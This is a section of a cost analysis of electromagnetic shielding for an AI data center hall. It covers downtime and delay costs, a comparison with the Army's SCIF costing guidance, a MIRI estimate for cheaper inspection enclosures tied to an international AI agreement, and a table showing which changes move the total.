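Lost computing could be the largest item or one of the smallest. Based on Epoch AI's figures, 10 MW of computing costs $85 million a year, including about $6 million for electricity, which the operator saves while the racks are off. An idle hour therefore costs about $9,000 for the whole hall, or about $840 for a group of seven racks. In the low estimate, one group stops for 12 hours a year while an electrician changes a filter. In the high estimate, the entire hall shuts down for two days, perhaps because someone has drilled through the steel.

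This comparison strongly supports keeping spare parts. A $50,000 spare filter set pays for itself if it prevents six hours of downtime across the hall, or two and a half days for one group of racks.

Epoch AI's method converts the cost of a building into a yearly charge of 13% of that cost, which covers wear and the return that investors expect. On that basis, the shield costs $0.9 million to $3.9 million a year including upkeep, or 1.0 to 4.6% of the $85 million a year it costs to own and run the hall.

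### What a late opening would cost

A delay costs about $6.6 million a month if the racks have arrived and can't be used in another hall. The figure depends heavily on how long the computers stay useful. If they last three years, Epoch AI's yearly cost per megawatt is about $13 million, and the delay would cost $10.3 million a month. If they last seven years, the yearly cost is about $7 million, and the delay would cost $5.3 million a month. If the company hasn't yet bought the racks, or can use them in another hall, only the building sits idle, which costs $1.0 million to $2.5 million a month.

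These figures exclude lost sales and the harm of falling behind a competitor. A company buys racks because it expects them to earn more than they cost, so the true loss is probably higher.

Acceptance testing is the most obvious place to save time. One crew needs about seven weeks for a full round of antenna tests. If the racks wait through all of it, the delay costs $10.6 million, while the engineers cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A second crew would halve the time and save about $5.3 million. The total hours of work would stay the same, so the extra cost would be mostly travel and another set of equipment.

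The command center in Wyoming shows that long delays are plausible. When awarded, its contract was worth up to $102.8 million and ran until August 3, 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Hensel Phelps to Build GBSD Integrated Command Center Under $103M Army Contract*. By May 2026 Temeyer gave the price as about $120 million, 17% more, and the completion date as March 2027, about seven months later than first planned. Temeyer doesn't give the reasons, and the shield may not have been one of them. The same delay at an AI hall full of idle racks would cost about $46 million, more than twice the high estimate for the whole shield.

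A shield doesn't have to delay the opening, though, because some electrical equipment now takes more than two years to arrive, according to CRE Daily. Welders could finish the shell and test it once in that time if the company ordered the filters and doors early enough. The second round of tests would still come at the end.

### Compared with an ordinary SCIF

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) estimates what SCIF requirements add to a building's price by multiplying the price per square foot of an ordinary office by a sum of factors. For a SCIF between 5,000 and 50,000 square feet in the United States, the factors are 0.40 for size, 0.10 for labor, and a third that depends on shielding. The third is 1.00 if the SCIF needs radio shielding and 0.30 if it doesn't, since it still has to be soundproof. SCIF requirements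 therefore add 150% of the office price with shielding and 80% without it.

The guidance expired in 2014, but it can still give a rough figure. DoD uses an office price of $503 per square foot in a worked example. Its size factors would raise that to about $620 for a building as small as the reference hall (6,458 square feet). Shielding would add 70% of $620, or $434 per square foot, which comes to $2.8 million for the whole hall.

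The Army's figure is little more than half the low estimate, and most of the difference is in the power and cooling. Without the filters, the entry vault and the coolant penetrations, the low estimate would be $3.4 million, fairly close to the Army's.

| Part of the shield | What drives its cost | Share of low subtotal | Share of high subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and corridor | Surface area | 49% | 39% |
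| Filters, vault and coolant penetrations | Power and heat | 32% | 43% |
| Doors, vents, fiber and alarms | Mostly fixed | 11% | 11% |
| Inspection and tests | Surface area and number of openings | 8% | 8% |

An ordinary SCIF of the same size might draw 30 kW, so it would need one small filter and no coolant pipes. If the reference hall's power doubled to 20 MW in the same room, the subtotal would rise by between $1.2 million and $5.5 million. Doubling the length of the room at the same power would add 1,560 m² of steel, which would cost between $1.6 million and $3.9 million. An AI company can save steel by packing its racks closely, but it would still need the filters.

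Fixed costs are higher per square metre in small rooms. Even a small office needs at least one shielded door, while the hall has six for 600 m². The Army's size factor follows the same pattern, falling from 0.60 below 5,000 square feet to 0.30 above 50,000.

The formula also includes the cost of security during construction, such as guards who watch the builders, which the hall's estimate leaves out. For a shielded SCIF of the hall's size, this security adds 100 to 140% of the office price, or $4.0 million to $5.6 million. A company that followed these rules in full could spend as much on it as on the cheapest version of the shield.

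### A cheaper enclosure for eight racks

In May 2026 MIRI estimated the cost of a much simpler enclosure, meant to help inspectors check that a data center obeys an international AI agreement. The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for a unit of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The reference hall would need ten such units, totaling $350,000 to $1.5 million.

This is less than a tenth of the full shield's price, but MIRI's design allows a little leakage, so a cheap sheet-metal enclosure is good enough. A company guarding its weights against a foreign intelligence service would want a stricter limit. The estimate also covers only parts, at the prices manufacturers might charge if data centers worldwide were buying them. It excludes the guards and inspectors that the design depends on.

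Filters are the main uncertainty here too. Manufacturers make most of them by hand, to order, and MIRI found it hard to predict what mass production would cost. MIRI got the bottom of its range by adding up the cost of a filter's main components and doubling the total to cover assembly and testing. If a manufacturer could sell at that price, the reference hall's filters would cost less too, although the hall's specification is stricter. MIRI's whole budget for eight racks is about the same as the $50,000 to $150,000 that the hall's estimate allows for one filter set, which feeds six or seven racks.

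The metal is a small part of the cost by MIRI's figures, too. MIRI prices raw steel at $590 to $840 a metric ton, so the 42 tons in the reference hall's 3 mm shell would cost $25,000 to $36,000. Even in the low estimate, cutting, hanging and welding the steel account for 98% of the shell's price.

### What moves the total

| Change | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $5.0 million | $19.2 million |
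| Filters cost twice as much | $5.8 million | $24.1 million |
| 60 dB instead of 100 dB, still welded | $4.5 million | $16.8 million |
| Pinned shell instead of welded | $3.5 million | $15.0 million |
| Retrofit of an empty hall | $6.5 million | $23.3 million |
| Retrofit that closes a working hall for six months | $46.0 million | $62.8 million |

**Filter price** matters far more in the high estimate, which includes 22 expensive sets. The cheapest way to reduce the uncertainty is to ask three or four manufacturers for quotations before designing anything else. Measuring the racks' current would also help, because the hall might run safely on twelve sets if the current is clean. Using ten fewer sets at $150,000 each would save $2.2 million, including contingency and design.

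A shield with 60 dB of attenuation needs the same welded sheet as one with 100 dB, so the table applies an assumed 30% saving only to the doors, filters, vents and coolant penetrations. This lowers the total by only 10 to 12%.

The National Coordinating Center for Communications expects 30 dB of protection to cost far less than 1% of the system at many sites, which suggests that larger savings are possible. But that level also lets the owner follow cheaper commercial standards for design and maintenance, and protect single racks instead of a building. The hall would need a different type of construction to save as much. Pinning the sheets, as engineers proposed in 1980, would cut the shell's price by 63%, but that method is unproven.

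Retrofitting a hall that is already running is by far the most expensive change. In the table, the 1980 study's 60% premium adds $1.5 million to $4.0 million to the cost of the shell. The racks also have to move out before anyone can weld a floor, and closing the hall for six months adds almost $40 million. Most of that cost would disappear if the company could run the racks elsewhere.
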